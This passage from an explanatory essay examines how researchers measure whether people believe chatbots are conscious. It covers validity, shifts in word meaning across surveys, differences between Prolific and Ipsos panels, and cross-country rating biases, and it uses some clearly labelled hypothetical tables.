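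It is hard to pay people for accurate answers about whether a chatbot is conscious, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers could pay people for matching the median answer in a survey of consciousness experts, but they would then be measuring what people think experts believe. Someone who is sure the experts are wrong would earn more by hiding their own view. Payment works better for identity beliefs, such as whether a person typed any of the messages, because researchers know the correct answer.

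The ten-country study asked an open-ended question about what had made the chatbot seem human. To tell whether people who gave high ratings believed the chatbot was conscious or were using the word loosely, researchers would need to ask each of them what they meant by "conscious".

Giving up money is evidence of what people believe about a chatbot only if the choice depends on that belief. In the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people could send some of their 100 points, which were worth real money, to the chatbot. It received three times that amount and decided how much to return. People's choices depended on whether they expected the chatbot to return the points, and a person can expect that of a machine with no feelings. The game in which people gave up money to avoid "harming" GPT-4 is a better test, but its replies pleaded with them to stop, so someone absorbed in the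 story might have paid without believing it could be harmed. In a cleaner version, researchers could wait until the next day, then offer people a small sum for permission to run a thousand insulting messages through the same model, without letting them see the replies. Someone who had only been pretending would have little reason to refuse.

Accepting the money would not prove disbelief either. Caviola suggests that people may say AI is sentient, and treat it differently in conversation, without making it an important issue when they vote. Similarly, many people who are sure that pigs suffer still eat pork. Researchers could allow for this gap between belief and action by measuring how much the same people would give up to spare an animal from a similar harm.

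Asking users again after a delay should separate pretence from belief, since most people stop pretending once the conversation ends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's style made little difference to what users believed a month after a single conversation. Users may have stopped pretending by then, but a real belief may also have faded, or the style may never have had an effect. Researchers would need to ask users both immediately after the conversation and a month later.

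### Whether a rating behaves like a belief

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, and psychologists look for two kinds of evidence for it. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different things.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a 1–5 rating for "conscious" measures belief in a chatbot's mind. They compare it with three other measures from the same people. The correlations in this table are made up.

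| Compared with | Correlation with the "conscious" rating |
|---|---|
| Stated probability that the chatbot can suffer | 0.25 |
| Money given up the next day to spare it | 0.10 |
| How much the person liked it | 0.60 |

The first two measures concern the chatbot's mind, so the rating's low correlations with them mean poor convergent validity. Liking a chatbot is different from thinking it has a mind, so the high correlation with liking means poor discriminant validity. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation the rating has in common with each measure, which is 36% for liking and only about 6% for the belief that the chatbot can suffer. If such ratings rose over several years, the most likely explanation would be that people had come to like chatbots more.

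Few real measures have been compared this way, but Kirk and colleagues' questions do fairly well. Answers about whether AI is conscious agreed well with one another but only weakly with answers about how conscious it seems, which is evidence of both kinds of validity. The evidence would be stronger if some of the measures were not questionnaire answers, because people who tend to pick high numbers do so on every question, which makes the answers agree.

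### A changed meaning that looks like erosion

Even a valid question can mislead researchers if its meaning changes between surveys. A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same belief give the same answer on average, regardless of year or group.

Suppose a survey asks, "How conscious is this chatbot, from 0 to 100?" Some people take "conscious" to mean that the chatbot keeps track of what they say, and they answer 80. The others take it to mean that the chatbot has feelings, and their answers average 10. If more people use the word in the first sense by the second survey, the average answer will rise even though nobody has changed their mind about what the chatbot can do or feel.

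| Survey | Share who take "conscious" to mean "keeps track" | Belief that it has feelings | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25% | 10 | 27.5 |
| 2030 | 50% | 10 | 45 |

The average answer has risen by 17.5 points, which looks like severe erosion. The two surveys follow different rules for turning a belief into an answer:

2026: average answer = 20 + 0.75 × belief

2030: average answer = 40 + 0.50 × belief

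If people had learned something in the meantime, and their belief that the chatbot has feelings had fallen from 10 to 5, the average answer in 2030 would still be 42.5. Researchers would report erosion even though users had become more sceptical. Only the meaning of the word has changed in this example, whereas the right answers to questions about memory or planning changed because chatbots gained new abilities.

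Researchers can compare average answers only if the rule linking belief to answers keeps the same starting point and gives belief the same weight. They can check this by asking several questions about the same belief. If answers about pain, fear and sadness all stay at 10 while answers about consciousness rise to 45, the word "conscious" has probably changed its meaning. But the check fails if answers to every question shift by the same amount, for instance because people have become more generous with high marks, since a real change in belief would look the same.

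Fixed definitions reduce the risk that answers change because respondents understand the words differently. The AIMS survey shows the same definition of sentience each time, although respondents may still interpret "experiences" or "suffering" differently over the years. Anthis and colleagues regard such differences as part of the public opinion they want to track. That is reasonable for a study of opinion, but researchers looking for erosion need to separate changes in interpretation from changes in belief.

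### Different panels give different answers

Answers can also depend on where researchers recruit participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS survey to two samples of US adults in November and December 2024. One had 1,099 people from Ipsos and other survey panels, chosen to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other had 1,510 people from Prolific, which many researchers use to study beliefs about AI. The team used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which matches the population on fewer characteristics.

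| Answer | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs already exist: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Average mind perception score (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. Some of those differences may be small, since even small differences can be significant in samples this large, but the gap on sentience is sizable. Among people who gave a definite answer, 27% of the first sample said that sentient AIs exist, compared with 15% of the Prolific sample.

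Researchers can't easily correct for this. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI. People who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it, and based on all the characteristics that Pauketat and colleagues measured, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2.2 points higher for mind perception. It scored 5.0 points lower, so those characteristics leave a gap of about 7.2 points unexplained. Something else about the people who join Prolific, or about how they answer surveys, must account for it.

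The first sample's "yes" figure could be higher partly because more of its respondents answered carelessly. If 10% of a sample chose at random between "yes", "no" and "not sure", about 3% of the whole sample would say yes to something that nobody believed. However, the AIMS researchers remove anyone who fails an attention check, and the comparison does not show which sample answered more carefully.

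The five-point gap between the samples is about as large as the difference in belief that Kirk and colleagues found between people who used warm and cold chatbots for four weeks, though the two scales differ. A team that surveyed people from Prolific one year and from Ipsos two years later could therefore find a five-point rise in mind perception even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Randomised experiments are much less vulnerable to this problem because the warm-chatbot and cold-chatbot groups come from the same panel, but the size of the effect could still differ between panels.

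### Comparing countries

Comparisons between countries have the same problem, and translation adds to it. In the ten-country study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated how humanlike the chatbot was at 3.98 out of 5 on average. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. The difference is more than half a standard deviation, although the researchers grouped the countries after seeing the results. The higher-rating group made up 600 of the 1,100 participants, so the study's overall percentages depend on which countries the researchers included.

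People in the first group may really have found the chatbot more humanlike, they may give higher ratings in general, or the translated words may have different meanings. In Spanish and Portuguese, for example, the everyday noun for consciousness can also mean conscience, so someone might call a chatbot conscious partly because it behaves considerately. The main text of the article by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reports no test of measurement invariance, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

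Researchers could also ask people in every country to rate something familiar, such as a pocket calculator. Suppose Brazilians gave the chatbot 4.0 and the calculator 2.5, while Germans gave them 3.3 and 1.8. Both would rate the chatbot 1.5 points above the calculator, so the difference between the countries would be in how generously people rate. Randomly assigning people within each country to different versions of the chatbot also keeps generosity from distorting the comparison, because it affects the ratings of every version equally. This doesn't work if people rate the plainest version so high that they have no room to rate the others higher.

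### The measures closest to belief

Asking users to rate how "conscious" a chatbot is on a five-point scale is among the weakest ways to measure what they believe. Users might choose a 4 because they literally believe the chatbot is conscious, but also because they are using the word loosely, pretending, or going along with the question. People who hardly thought about consciousness also gave high ratings when asked. It is better to treat these ratings as records of an impression.

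The best existing question for finding out how many people think AI has experiences is probably the one Dreksler and colleagues used, to which the public's median answer was 5%. Its definition of subjective experience discourages people from using the term loosely, and asking for a probability separates how unsure they are from how much experience they think AI has. The AIMS sentience question is a good choice for tracking public opinion over time if the researchers keep using the same panels, because its definition stays fixed and people can say they are unsure.

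For comparing chatbots, Kirk and colleagues' belief questions come closest to measuring what users believe. One asks whether AI assistants are "actually conscious or sentient in a fundamental sense", which is very close to the question that Clark and Fischer say would show whether a user is speaking metaphorically. Others ask about emotions and pain, so the result is less likely to depend on one ambiguous word. Because the researchers assigned the warm and cold versions at random, compliance should raise both groups' answers by similar amounts and have little effect on the difference between them.

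Pretence may not cancel out in this way, since users are more inclined to play along with a warm chatbot. That could partly explain why the gap was 11 points for how conscious AI seems and only about 5 for whether it is conscious. Some of those 5 points could also be pretence that carried over into answers to the more literal questions. It would help show how many of the 5 points reflect belief if researchers asked the same people again a month after their last conversation and offered them a private choice that involved giving something up.
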